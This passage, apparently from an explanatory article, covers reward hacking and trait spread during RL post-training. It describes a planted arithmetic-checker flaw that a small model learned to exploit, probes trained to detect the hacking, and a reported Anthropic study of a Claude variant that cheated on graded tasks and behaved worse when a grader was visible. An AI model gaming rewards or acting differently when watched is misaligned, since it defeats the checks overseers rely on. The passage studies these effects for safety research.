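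Honesty is not one of the seven concepts. The study tested the accuracy of answers, but a false answer isn't dishonest if the model gives it because it lacks the fact. An internal measure of honesty would have to compare the model's statements with what its activations represent as true, which is harder than separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A probe for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is given. The forum experimenter who compared the weights and activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct also planted such a flaw to see whether a probe could detect a model exploiting it. The model had to solve arithmetic problems such as 25 − 12 − 18. The checker accepted the right answer, −5, but also accepted 55, which comes from treating every minus sign as a plus.

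At first the model never produced the second kind of answer, so RL could not reinforce it. The experimenter then put the wrong answer in the prompt as the result of "a previous attempt", added an example that copied it, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the share of answers that exploited the flaw rose from 0% to 100%, and true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

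The experimenter then trained a probe to separate hacked from honest answers. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random hacked answer above a random honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.998 at the best layer when it used the average activation over the whole answer. It scored 0.565 when it used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

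The probe's high score is less impressive because the same information was visible in the text. A hacked answer copied a number from the prompt, so a program that compared the two numbers identified every case. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because adding all the terms makes the result larger. The probe did detect a real pattern, since it scored only 0.54 when the experimenter shuffled the labels.

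The probe's failure before the answer is harder to interpret. The experimenter takes it to mean that whether the model copies is determined only as it writes, but a probe could also fail if RL had given the model the same tendency to copy on every prompt. If the activations before the answer always led to copying half the time, with chance deciding each case, no probe could predict from them which answers would be hacked. Comparing the tuned model with the base model on the same prompts could reveal such a tendency, because the base model would lack it.

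The experimenter also tried to produce a less visible hack by requiring at least four lines of working. Copying the number no longer earned a reward, but the model could have written false steps that led to the wrong answer. Instead, the hack rate stayed near zero and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, so the experiment never produced the kind of hack for which a probe would be most useful. It also tested only one small model on an artificial task, and a more capable model might find subtler exploits.

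Claims that internals reveal more than outputs therefore need a comparison with the best available check on the text. A probe could still be useful if it gave a warning before the answer, caught cases the text check missed, or worked where nobody can easily check the answer. Wu and Tang (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* that signals in a model's representations can help to detect or reduce reward hacking. Developers could use such a signal during training to reduce hacking even if a text check detected it equally well.

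The choice of test prompts matters here too. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Comparing activations on ordinary harmful requests could miss such a change completely. The result also limits what we can infer from the small changes after GRPO in the study by Elcock and colleagues, who did not set out to train on flawed rewards.

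### Where these traits come from

RL may leave safety-related behaviour mostly unchanged because earlier training has already set it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that many of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviours come from SFT rather than RL. A comparison that starts just before RL would not show how those behaviours arose. All four models in the study by Elcock and colleagues had also learned safety-related behaviour before the experiment began.

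RL can still change these traits when the reward targets them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers supplemented a model's usual RL training with a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, honesty, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. These behavioural changes don't show what changed inside the model.

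The starting model also affects what RL can amplify. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simplified model of RL to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, like those between the two correct answers in the earlier four-answer example. Large training runs may behave differently.

A trait can also spread without being rewarded directly. Suppose 20 of a model's 30 correct answers flatter the user, as do 20 of its 70 wrong answers. If RL rewards only correctness, and removes the wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in the same proportions, the share of answers that flatter the user rises from 40% to 67%.

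*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For answers to a single question, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, s)

where s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is taken over the old model's answers. In the flattery example, w is 3.33 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the covariance is 0.27, which is the rise from 40% to 67%.

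In one experiment, the reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The equation closely reproduced the trait's rise or fall over repeated GRPO updates. This match is expected, because the equation is true by definition when researchers know the old and new probabilities. The equation is more useful for explaining why a trait spread. It also implies that a trait can't become more common if no answer has it, as happened with the forum experimenter's first planted flaw.

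Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. The collaborators include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they aim to help developers remove the pressures that favour misaligned traits. Comparing the models before and after RL can't identify those pressures, because a trait may look the same in the finished model whether the reward favoured it directly or favoured something else that came with it.
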